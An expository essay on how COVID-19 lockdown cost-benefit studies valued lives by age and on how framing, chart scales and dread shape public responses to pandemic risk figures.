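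Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. In *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Robinson stresses that the $1,000 is the actual measurement and that the conversion to $10 million is only for convenience. The $10 million is neither what anyone would pay to escape certain death nor what a government thinks a particular person is worth.

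Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, illustrates the method with 10,000 janitors who could work at either a high school or a nuclear power plant. If the plant carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death and the janitors will work there for an extra $1,000 a year, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. Real studies compare many occupations and adjust for other things that affect pay. Three American federal agencies use central values of about $10 million in 2019 dollars. Economists can also ask people about such trade-offs in surveys, as Dutch researchers did during the pandemic.

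The method works only if workers know the dangers and can demand more money for facing them. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) disputes that they do. A janitor who has never seen the plant's accident record, or who can find no other job, may accept the risk for no extra pay, and the calculation would then put a low value on his life.

*The benefits of coronavirus suppression* points out that the usual American figure mainly reflects the preferences of current workers. That figure could change dramatically if it included what relatives would pay to keep someone alive, or allowed for children and future generations. Kniesner and Viscusi's *A Tale of the Tails* notes that regulators often need values for children and old people, while most of the research concerns people of working age. This is a serious weakness for COVID-19, because the people most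 likely to die were mostly too old to be in the wage studies.

### Three ways of adjusting for age

Robinson and colleagues valued the same 88,243 deaths by three rules to see how much this gap matters. All three start from the US health department's central value of $10.63 million for a person of about 40.

The flat rule applies $10.63 million to every death. The life-year rule divides $10.63 million by the discounted number of years a 40-year-old can expect to live, which gives $455,484 per year. It then multiplies that figure by the years each victim had left. The middle-age rule follows wage studies in which the value of a life rises through early adulthood, peaks in the forties and then declines.

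| Rule | Value at 5–14 | Value at 35–44 | Value at 65–74 | Value at 85 and over | Average per COVID-19 death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $10.63m | $10.63m | $10.63m | $10.63m | $10.63m |
| Life-year | $13.37m | $10.63m | $5.68m | $2.03m | $4.47m |
| Middle-age | $5.38m | $10.63m | $8.15m | $8.15m | $8.31m |

A measure that costs $6 million for each death it prevents is worth adopting under the flat and middle-age rules but not under the life-year rule. At $9 million, it is worth adopting only under the flat rule. Robinson and colleagues applied the rules to Thunström and colleagues' study, which estimated that social distancing would save 1.24 million American lives at a cost of $7.2 trillion, or about $5.8 million for each death prevented. The benefit is $13.16 trillion under the flat rule, $10.30 trillion under the middle-age rule and $5.54 trillion under the life-year rule. The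 epidemic, the policy and its cost are the same in all three calculations, but the cost exceeds the benefit only under the life-year rule.

The three rules differ over facts as well as moral outlook. The flat rule treats all deaths alike and the life-year rule treats all years alike, but the middle-age rule is meant to reflect what people actually pay for safety. The evidence on what they pay is poor. The wage study that Robinson and colleagues used covered people aged 18 to 62, so they gave everyone older the value for a 62-year-old and everyone younger the value for an 18-year-old. As a result, a child appears to be worth half as much as a 40-year-old, although other research suggests that values for children may be up to twice those for middle-aged adults.

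The statistical treatment matters as much as the choice of rule. The $8.31 million average comes from a version of the wage study that adjusts for workers' year of birth. Without that adjustment the average is $4.18 million, even lower than under the life-year rule, and social distancing again fails the test. Some studies of older people's own choices find that the value falls with age, while others find that it stays constant or rises. Estimates from the medical spending of Americans over 66 are around $1 million at age 67. Robinson and colleagues also say that neither theory nor evidence supports the life-year rule's assumption that every year has the same value.

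Whether Israel's lockdowns were worth their cost depends on the rule used to account for age. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* estimates that they cost between $3.1 million and $10.6 million for each death prevented. Judged by the American averages, which may not suit Israel, the lowest figure passes under every rule, while the highest passes only under the flat rule, and barely. Israel's main vaccination campaign cost about $61,000 for each death prevented, which is low enough to support it without settling what a year of life is worth at 85.

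### Opposite verdicts in the United States and Britain

American and British economists published cost-benefit studies in 2020 that seem to contradict each other. Thunström and colleagues found that social distancing in the United States would be worth $5.2 trillion more than it cost. Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, valued the lives it would save at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per American household. Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives*, found that the British lockdown of March to June had cost more than it saved, even on their most favourable assumptions.

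Greenstone and Nigam deliberately left out the costs of distancing, so their result doesn't show whether it was justified. The value they place on preventing a death falls with age, from $15.8 million for a person in their thirties to $3.7 million for one in their seventies and $1.5 million from 80 on, as ProMarket reports. The average over the 1.76 million deaths that distancing would prevent is about $4.5 million, close to the average under the life-year rule. Their total is huge mainly because they expected so many deaths without distancing.

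Thunström and colleagues valued every death prevented at $10 million, whereas Miles and colleagues used the limit applied by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service on which treatments are worth paying for. That limit is £30,000 for one quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life adjusted for health. By standard life tables, British COVID-19 victims had lost 10.1 years on average, which makes each death prevented worth about £300,000. Miles and colleagues thought 5 years more realistic after allowing for the victims' existing illnesses, which lowers the value to £150,000.

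Miles set out the case most favourable to lockdown in VoxEU's *UK lockdown balancing costs against benefits*. He took Imperial College London's forecast of 500,000 deaths if nobody changed their behaviour, subtracted the 60,000 excess deaths that had occurred, and credited the lockdown with saving the other 440,000 lives. He counted only two thirds of the output that the country was expected to lose in 2020 as a cost of lockdown, reasoning that people would have stayed at home to some extent anyway. He left out later losses, missed cancer checks and the damage to education.

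| | Thunström and colleagues, United States | VoxEU, United Kingdom, most favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 1.24 million | 440,000 |
| Value of each death prevented | $10 million | £300,000 |
| Total benefit | $12.4 trillion | £132 billion |
| Total cost | $7.2 trillion | about £200 billion |
| Cost of each death prevented | $5.8 million | about £454,000 |
| Verdict | Worth it | Not worth it |

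In these figures, the British lockdown cost far less per death prevented than American social distancing did, yet only the lockdown was judged not worth its cost, because the team studying it put a much lower value on each death prevented. If the two teams swapped values, both verdicts in the table would reverse.

At £300,000 for each death prevented, a lockdown that cost £200 billion had to prevent about 667,000 deaths to break even. The Imperial forecast for a country that did nothing was 500,000 deaths, so the lockdown would have failed this test even if it had prevented all of them. At £2 million for each death, it had to prevent only 100,000. No plausible estimate of the lockdown's effect would justify its cost at a value as low as Miles's, while nearly all plausible estimates would at one as high as the American figure.

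Miles defended the NICE price as consistent. The health service uses it for cancer, heart disease and dementia, so paying much more to prevent a death from COVID-19 would favour victims of one disease over others. He also asked why, if a year of life were worth twenty times as much, no country spends anything like that on health care. He accepted that two or three times the NICE price might be reasonable, but thought that the lockdown's costs would probably still have exceeded its benefits.

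At £60,000 for each year of life, which Miles acknowledged is a common figure in Britain, the benefit of the lockdown in his most favourable case doubles to £264 billion and exceeds the cost. Miles thought that case wildly unlikely, since people had begun to take precautions before the lockdown. He may be right, but the dispute is then about how many deaths lockdowns prevented.

Others doubt that the NICE price fits the problem. In *Is the lockdown worth it?*, the economist Julian Jessop, who supported the lockdown, wonders whether the method for approving a medicine suits a national emergency, and remarks that nobody assessed the Second World War that way. A better reason for doubt is that NICE's limit governs spending by the health service, which has a finite budget, so money spent on one patient is not available for another. The limit was never meant to measure how much of their own income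 people would give up to avoid dying. This is a strong objection, but it does not justify $10 million either.

That figure comes from tiny risks and may not apply to large ones. Thunström and colleagues' benefit of $12.4 trillion is about $37,800 for every American. Robinson and colleagues observe that a typical person may pay $1,000 to reduce a risk by 1 in 10,000, but most could not pay $100,000 to reduce it by 1 in 100. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* therefore lowers the value when the change in risk is large.

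Greenstone took the opposite view in a podcast by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, saying that people might pay more when the risk is big. The two views fit different questions. People cannot pay more for protection than they have, but the compensation they might demand before agreeing to be exposed has no such limit. Which question is right depends on whether people were entitled to protection from the virus, and wage studies cannot be used to determine that.

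Several assumptions about facts also separate the studies:

- Hospitals. Thunström and colleagues assumed that the fatality rate triples, to 1.5%, for patients beyond the hospitals' capacity, and Greenstone and Nigam attributed 630,000 of the lives saved to keeping intensive care units from overflowing. Miles and colleagues argued that the health service had added enough beds to cope with up to 200,000 excess deaths. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* estimates the benefit of lockdown for several European countries at 8% to 14% of a year's output if hospitals can treat everyone and at 30% to 70% if they cannot.
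- Time. Miles counted the output lost in 2020 alone, whereas Thunström and colleagues added up losses over 30 years. In their model the lives are all saved in the first year but the economy never quite catches up, so a long enough horizon would eventually turn the net benefit negative.
- Future treatments. Kent (2020), in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, criticises Miles and colleagues for omitting the value of treatments that might arrive later. A person who avoids infection until there is a better drug has gained something that a count of deaths up to June misses.

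Even so, the value placed on a life seems to matter most. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* (Iwamoto, 2021) compares six studies of lockdown and social distancing in the United States and Britain. Excluding Thunström and colleagues' figure, the cost of each death prevented ranged from about $230,000 to $1.1 million in the American studies and from £187,000 to £454,000 in the British ones. The value placed on each death prevented ranged more widely, from $338,000 to $10 million in the American studies. Iwamoto suspects that these values are more often too high than too low, partly because the victims were older than the average person and partly because someone saved by a lockdown in April may die in the next wave.

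The value placed on a life also affects how long a lockdown should last. *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a review, includes a British model by Robert Rowthorn in which a 10-week lockdown is the best choice only if each life is worth more than £10 million. People who value a life differently may therefore disagree about when to end a lockdown, even if they all favour one.

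### Whether a life should count for less with age

Many people reject these calculations because they refuse to put a price on a life. Greenstone replies in the podcast that societies do it anyway. A country could give every driver a private road lined with airbags and end traffic deaths, but none does because people want other things too. He adds that when a cost is stated in dollars and the benefit is not, the cost tends to outweigh the benefit in decisions. His argument shows that a government cannot avoid implying some value for a life, but not which value is right.

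Age weighting is harder to defend to the public. The same podcast describes the "senior discount" that the US Environmental Protection Agency once tried to apply to old people's lives. The reaction was so fierce that the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, had to back down.

Robinson and colleagues attribute part of the opposition to a misunderstanding, since the figures describe what people would pay to reduce their own risks, not what anyone else thinks they are worth. They are right about the meaning, but the figures still affect who is protected. An agency that uses a lower figure for people over 80 will reject some measures that would have protected them and adopt equally effective measures that protect people of 40. An 85-year-old who is denied protection gains little from hearing that nobody was judging her worth. Robinson and colleagues accept that the figures raise moral questions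 even when people understand them correctly.

ProMarket offers a different defence of Greenstone and Nigam, who value the life of an 85-year-old at about a tenth of a 30-year-old's. It treats their total as a minimum, so if the benefits are large even on this narrow count, the case for distancing is strong. But a minimum can only support a measure that passes the cost-benefit test, not count against one that fails, so it gives no guidance in cases where age weighting changes the verdict.

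The principle that all persons have equal worth seems to favour the flat rule, which counts every death equally. But this rule gives saving two 90-year-olds for a few months priority over saving one 20-year-old, which many people would resist. Under the life-year rule, it takes about six people aged 85 or over to outweigh one person of around 20.

Supporters of age weighting can say that it does not rank people. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that protects the young first can benefit each person at some stage of life, which no rule based on race or sex could do. This argument is weaker for today's 85-year-olds, who did not grow up under such a rule and would now get lower priority without having benefited from it when young.

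Adjusting for health raises the same problem more acutely. Miles and colleagues reduced the figure from 10 years to 5 partly on the factual claim that people with diabetes or heart disease die sooner, and partly on the judgement that a year in poor health is worth less than a year in good health. Someone with a lifelong disability could accept the factual claim but object to the judgement, because it makes her life less worth saving at every age. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of a book on risk communication, points out more generally that a single summary figure does not satisfy people who believe that certain individuals deserve special protection.

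Conversable Economist's *Putting Monetary Values on Health Costs of Coronavirus* (2021) describes a compromise proposed by the economist Kip Viscusi. A government would use one value of a statistical life for the whole population, rather than trying to give everyone the same level of risk or the same life expectancy. It would spend up to the same amount to prevent an expected death whether the people at risk were rich or poor, old or young.

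Valuing every life the same can still harm the people it is meant to treat equally. Suppose a safety rule cuts each poor worker's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and costs each of them $800 in wages. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $1,000 each, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. But if the workers would have paid only $300 for the extra safety, the rule leaves them worse off in their own judgment. Robinson and colleagues make this point and want every cost-benefit study to come with an analysis of who pays and who gains. Where the imbalance is bad, the government can compensate the losers, for example through unemployment benefits.

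Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, criticized the value of a statistical life in his June 2020 paper *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?* In his wider work he argues for judging policies by their effects on people's well-being, with extra weight for the badly off if one cares about fairness. Standard cost-benefit analysis counts $1,000 lost by a cleaner the same as $1,000 lost by a surgeon, although the cleaner is likely to suffer more. Under Adler's approach, a lockdown that put low-paid people out of work would look worse than its effect on national income suggests, and one that came with generous support for them would look less harmful. People using this approach still have to make value judgments about how much worse it is for a poor person to lose $1,000 and how much extra weight the poor should get.

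Some comparisons leave money out. Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lives saved and lost in the first six month*, compared the COVID-19 deaths that American policies may have averted with the deaths that the economic downturn may have caused. This avoids putting a price on a life, but the choice between counting deaths and counting life-years still matters because the two groups may differ in age. Counted in life-years, one death at 40 from the effects of the downturn is almost equal to three deaths at 80 from the virus.

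## How wording and charts change the response to the same figures

People who agree on whether to count deaths or life-years may still react differently to the same count because they heard it in different words or saw it on a different chart. Psychologists call this a framing effect when the information is equivalent and only its presentation differs. The best-known demonstration concerns an epidemic.

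### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. They asked the students to choose between two programmes and to treat the stated results as exact scientific estimates. One group read the results as lives saved, and another read them as deaths.

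| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die: 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes. The certain option leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead in both versions, yet most students chose it in the first and rejected it in the second. University teachers and doctors reversed their choices in the same way.

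Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each additional unit matters less the farther they already are from that point. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels bigger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. "200 people will be saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "400 people will die" sets it at no deaths, so every death is a loss.

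Suppose, as a simplification, that the felt size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of people saved or lost. Saving 200 for certain then scores 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 scores only 8.2, so people would choose the certain option. Losing 400 for certain scores minus 20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 scores minus 16.3, so people would choose the gamble.

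Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. This explains why people are reluctant to bet on a coin toss that would win or lose them equal sums. But loss aversion does not cause the reversal in the disease problem. If every loss counts double, the last two scores become minus 40 and minus 32.7, and the gamble still scores higher.

Loss aversion matters when a single choice involves both gains and losses, as a lockdown does. Before a lockdown, the freedoms it would take away are losses, and people may see the lives it would save as gains. Once it is in force, they may see reopening as a gain in freedom and a loss of lives. If people take the current situation as their reference point, loss aversion will lead them to favour whichever policy is already in place.

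People also respond differently when a risk is described in steps. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic questions, most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75. When both chances were a tenth as large, most made the opposite choice, preferring a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. A third version said there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease. Lives were at risk only in that case, and the choice was then between a certain loss of 75 and an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10% and 8%, but people chose as they had in the first version. An official who describes what will happen "if the new strain arrives" may therefore get a different response from one who gives the overall chances.

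### How big the effect is

Later studies confirmed the effect but found it smaller. Researchers usually measure it in standard deviations, and by a common conversion the 1981 result comes to about 1.2. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, combined 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and put the effect on risky choices at 0.44. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgements, with almost 50,000 participants, and found an effect of 0.50. They also found signs of publication bias, which tends to inflate an average because studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

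*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) put the question to 88,181 people in 47 countries between late March and the end of May 2020. The disease in the question was still unnamed, but it now threatened the respondent's own country. The framing effect was 0.69, compared with 0.60 in a large replication project from before the pandemic. If people overall had chosen the certain option half the time, an effect of 0.69 would mean that about 65% chose it when they read about lives saved and 35% when they read about deaths. The effect was slightly larger among people who felt more stressed or more worried about the coronavirus, and smaller among those who recognised the problem.

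The version of the problem people read made no visible difference to whether they said they were doing everything they could to reduce the spread of the virus. Rachev and colleagues also review studies that put the coronavirus itself into the scenario. In one, the wording changed which programme people chose but was unrelated to their support for real preventive measures. In another, researchers told some people that a lockdown could save 100,000 lives and others that 100,000 people could die without one, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how long the measures should last.

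These studies leave open whether wording works better when it is aimed directly at the behaviour in question. Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, tested this in 84 countries. Some people read that there was "so much to gain" and that they could protect themselves and others by taking four precautions. Others read that there was "so much to lose" and that they could endanger themselves and others by not taking them. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* lists the outcomes measured as anxiety, intentions to follow the guidelines, attitudes to prevention policies and interest in further information. The loss messages made people more anxious but had little or no effect on the other outcomes. The results were the same for three versions of the wording and 560 ways of processing and analysing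 the data.

*Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis* (Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo, 2021), a smaller study, seems to contradict this. It reports that health messages about gains increased intentions to take precautions and that messages about losses increased perceived risk. But its 319 participants chose the message they believed would be more effective, whereas Dorison and colleagues compared people who had read different messages. Dorison's method is the better test, because people can be wrong about what would persuade them.

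### Linear and logarithmic charts

Newspapers and governments charted the growth of the epidemic on linear and logarithmic scales. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal numbers, so the step from 0 to 1,000 deaths is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. On a logarithmic scale, they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Deaths that grow by the same percentage every day form a curve that gets steeper on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

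In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of the country's COVID-19 death toll up to 18 April 2020. Half saw it on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. They were asked whether deaths had risen more in the six days up to 6 April or in the six days after. The published estimates imply that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, which people could not answer from news reports, the figures were about 92% and 10%. The linear group also predicted the death toll a week later more accurately, though most people in both groups missed the plausible range.

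People understood the two charts very differently, but it is much less clear that the charts changed anyone's opinions. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear chart worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing businesses in the first place and less willing to wear masks. In the simple comparison between the two groups, however, the difference in worry was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.08), and support for closing businesses and willingness to wear masks were almost identical. The linear group wanted businesses to reopen about two days later, on an average wait of about 65 days, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

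Most of the policy effects appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the charts. People gave those answers after seeing a chart, and the chart strongly influenced them. The unadjusted comparison is more trustworthy, because adjusting for such answers can make randomly assigned groups less alike. About nine in ten people with the linear chart got the question about the invented infection right, against one in ten with the logarithmic chart. Looking only at those who got it right therefore means comparing nearly everyone in the first group with an unusually skilled minority of the second, whose opinions may differ for reasons unrelated to the chart.

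A Canadian experiment from earlier that month supports the same conclusion. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, showed 2,500 people the country's cases on a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart at all. The three groups gave essentially the same answers when asked whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected to be allowed back to work. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had either already made up their minds or seen so many charts that one more made no difference, but they cannot tell which. Support was also so high, with 54% giving the maximum score of 10, that a dramatic chart could not have raised it much, though a reassuring one could have lowered it.

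### Underestimating exponential growth

Charts can also make people more or less likely to expect cases to rise by a constant number when they are multiplying, a common forecasting mistake that psychologists call exponential growth bias. If 1,000 cases double every three days, there are more than a million after 30 days, but someone who adds 1,000 every three days will predict 11,000.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most when the chart was linear and its axis ran up to 10,000, as it would if the chart also showed a country with a worse outbreak. Early growth looks almost flat on such a chart. Their estimates were much better on logarithmic charts, and about right when cases grew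 by an average of 31% a day.

This seems to conflict with Romano and colleagues' finding that the linear chart led to better predictions. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, argue that each scale suits a different task. They gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented cases in three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked in which of two periods cases had increased more, 95% were right with the linear chart and 42% with the logarithmic one. When asked which of two countries a third was likely to follow, 60% were right with the linear chart and 96% with the logarithmic one. When asked to predict the number of future cases, students underestimated it on the linear scale and overestimated it on the logarithmic one.

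The stage of the epidemic probably also matters. American deaths rose 39%, from 39,014 to 54,256, in the week that Romano and colleagues asked people to predict. At 31% a day, they would have risen more than sixfold. Growth had slowed enough by then that extending the curve on a linear chart by eye gave a reasonable prediction, whereas in early March the same method would have given a dangerously low one.

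Helping people understand exponential growth increased their support for social distancing in a March 2020 experiment by Lammers, Crusius and Gast. The experiment corrected a false belief, so its result is not a pure framing effect. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, explaining people's tendency to underestimate such growth has reduced this bias in some studies but not in others. Describing growth by its doubling time also reduces it. "Cases are rising by 26% a day" and "cases are doubling every three days" state the same rate, but the second makes the danger easier to see.

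### Accurate statements that leave something out

During the pandemic, officials and journalists often said that most of the people dying were old. This was true, but it could mislead younger people about their own chance of catching the virus. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Perception, Risk Communication, and Behavioral Intentions*, tested this on 2,483 Americans in May 2020, using Chinese data. Some participants read that people under 50 made up a small minority of deaths, some read that they made up nearly half of positive tests, and some read both. On a scale from impossible (0) to certain (100), participants under 50 rated their own chance of infection at 48 after the message about deaths, 52 after the message about infections, and 51 after both.

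The effect is small, about 0.14 standard deviations, but the mistake behind it is easy to make. Young people's share of deaths does not show how easily they catch the virus, and by itself it shows little about how likely an old person is to die. In the same data, people aged 50 and over accounted for 93.7% of the deaths, yet only 4% of those who tested positive died. Participants told the fatality rate for each age group rated their chance of dying, if infected, at 32 on average, compared with 40 among those told nothing.

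None of the messages significantly affected whether people thought the government was overreacting or wanted to get back to normal as soon as possible. Political outlook had much larger effects. On a 100-point scale of willingness to wear a mask indoors, liberals scored 84 and conservatives 70. Reading the fatality rates seemed to widen the gap. Conservatives who read them were less willing to wear a mask than conservatives who read nothing, while liberals who read them were more willing.

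A different kind of statement about age did affect a policy choice. *Health versus Wealth During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lesschaeve, Glaurdić and Mochtak, 2021) reports a survey of 7,049 people in Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia and Serbia in April and May 2020. Each person chose one of ten scenarios for how long to keep restrictions. In the Bosnian version, these ranged from 200 deaths and a 30-point rise in unemployment to 82,000 deaths and a 3-point rise. Half the people also read that the extra deaths would mainly be among the old, while unemployment would mainly hit the young and harm the prospects of future generations.

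Of the people who read the extra sentences, 56% chose a scenario with more than the minimum number of deaths, four percentage points more than among those who did not. Many of them may have been unwilling to accept many more deaths, because choosing 400 deaths instead of 200 was enough to be counted. The sentences had about the same effect on young and old. Distrust of the government was associated with a larger difference. Of those who expected it to keep some of its emergency powers permanently, 61.5% accepted more deaths, compared with 52.5% of those who did not.

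By the strict definition this is not a framing effect, because the extra sentences supplied a fact about who would bear the costs. People who care about fairness between generations have good reason to consider that fact. Palma, Huseynov and Nayga (2022), in *Health versus income amid COVID-19*, found something similar with real money. Their American participants divided donations between a health charity and one that supports people's incomes, and on average gave 56% to health. Drawing attention to the harm COVID-19 was doing to health increased that share.

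### Whether framing effects are mistakes

Tversky and Kahneman thought a rational person's preferences should not reverse when only the description changes. They compared the way a choice is described to a viewpoint in the mountains. One peak may look taller than another from the valley and shorter from the ridge, but a careful observer does not conclude that the mountains have changed. By this standard, people who would choose the certain option in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other are making a mistake.

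Two descriptions of the same figures may convey different information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of words beyond their literal meaning. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was. An official who says that 400 out of 600 people will die, rather than that 200 will be saved, may likewise be hinting that the programme is a poor one.

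The psychologist David Mandel argues that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since it does not mention the other 400, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Someone who reads the sentences this way is right to prefer the certain option in the first version and avoid it in the second. Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact. But when the researchers Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added the word "exactly" to the problem, they still found the effect. So the ambiguity probably explains only part of the reversal.

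The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can know two descriptions refer to the same thing and still reasonably value it differently under each, because each brings out a different reason. For example, a lockdown can be described as protecting grandparents or as keeping children away from their friends. Both descriptions are accurate, and someone moved by both is not confused. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, likewise concludes that framing effects show human judgement adapting to its circumstances, not simply irrationality.

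Bermúdez's defence fits the lockdown better than the disease problem. "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" give the same reason for choosing, because counting survivors and counting deaths are two ways of describing one outcome. Someone who sees both versions side by side and accepts that the numbers are exact has no good reason to choose differently. A lockdown's effects on the old and on the young are separate considerations, so it is not a mistake to respond to each of them, and the likelier mistake is to hear only one before deciding.

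### How much lasting disagreement framing can explain

Wording can keep two groups' opinions apart only if the groups keep hearing different versions. Lesschaeve and colleagues' experiment suggests that if everyone in one group had heard the argument about the young and the old, and nobody in the other had, the two would differ by about four percentage points. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other had heard it, the difference would be 1.6 points. By comparison, the gap between Biden and Trump voters on opening schools was probably around 20 points even when they had read the same text.

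Changes in what people believe seem to matter more than changes in wording. *Lives or Livelihoods?* (2021) describes an experiment that gave Americans different information about what restrictions would cost the economy. Lowering the cost they expected by one standard deviation raised support for lockdowns by half as much as being a Democrat did. When Dorison and colleagues reworded the benefits of precautions, attitudes to policy barely changed. The pandemic evidence also fits the title of Amsalem and Zoizner's (2020) review of political framing experiments, *Real, but Limited*.

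These experiments mostly showed people one message or one chart, once. Years of one-sided coverage might have a larger effect, and so might an early description that people adopt before they have an opinion. Sevi and colleagues' survey came too late to test the effect of an early description. When it began on 3 April 2020, Canadians had lived with restrictions for weeks, and most already gave staying at home the highest level of support on the scale.

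## Dread, worldview and party loyalty

Differences in wording and charts explain little of the lasting disagreement over COVID-19. People who read the same death toll in the same words can differ in how frightened they are, partly because they respond differently to features of the hazard, such as whether they can avoid it. Their fear also depends on their beliefs about how society should work and on which politicians they trust.

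### Voluntary and imposed risks

People tolerate some dangers much more readily than others that kill as many. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance of danger and benefit by trial and error, so its accident records reveal what it will tolerate. For activities such as hunting, driving and flying, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefit. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

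On that estimate, a skier who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the slopes each year would tolerate only a 1 in 10 million chance from a nearby power station that was worth as much to him. Starr also estimated that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much to them.

Accident records show what people put up with, though, not necessarily what they would choose. Someone may live beside a dangerous factory because he has never heard of the danger or cannot afford to move. It can also be hard to tell which risks are voluntary. Sumption argued that people who went out during the epidemic chose the risk, and Poole replied that pub staff had little choice. If people judge imposed risks so much more harshly, two people who agree on the fatality rate could reach very different views of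 COVID-19 just by classifying the risk differently.

### How people rate hazards

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some participants ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky.

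Participants also rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how far skill or care can prevent death. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

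The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Hazards that people rated as catastrophic also tended to be the ones they rated as fatal and frightening. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the pattern. Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while an unfamiliar hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Slovic's review, *Perception of risk* (1987), made the two dimensions widely known. Later studies repeatedly found a third, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

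In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online in 2013 with 83 Americans, but excluded eight who had not read the instructions. The table compares the rankings of some of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest. The 2013 ranks are based on average scores.

| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters, 1970s | Risk experts, 1970s | Americans, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
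| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 | joint 3 |
| Surgery | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Swimming | 19 | 10 | 22 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 | joint 23 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, but the lay rankings did not. Lay people's estimates of annual deaths were fairly close to the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death tolls does not fully explain the difference. Lay people ranked nuclear power first although they did not think it killed the most people in a normal year.

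Experts and lay people also gave similar ratings on the nine scales. Both groups rated nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and catastrophic, placing it at or near the bad end of almost every scale. They agreed that it was dreadful but disagreed about whether dreadfulness should count towards its risk. Better accident statistics would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to define risk.

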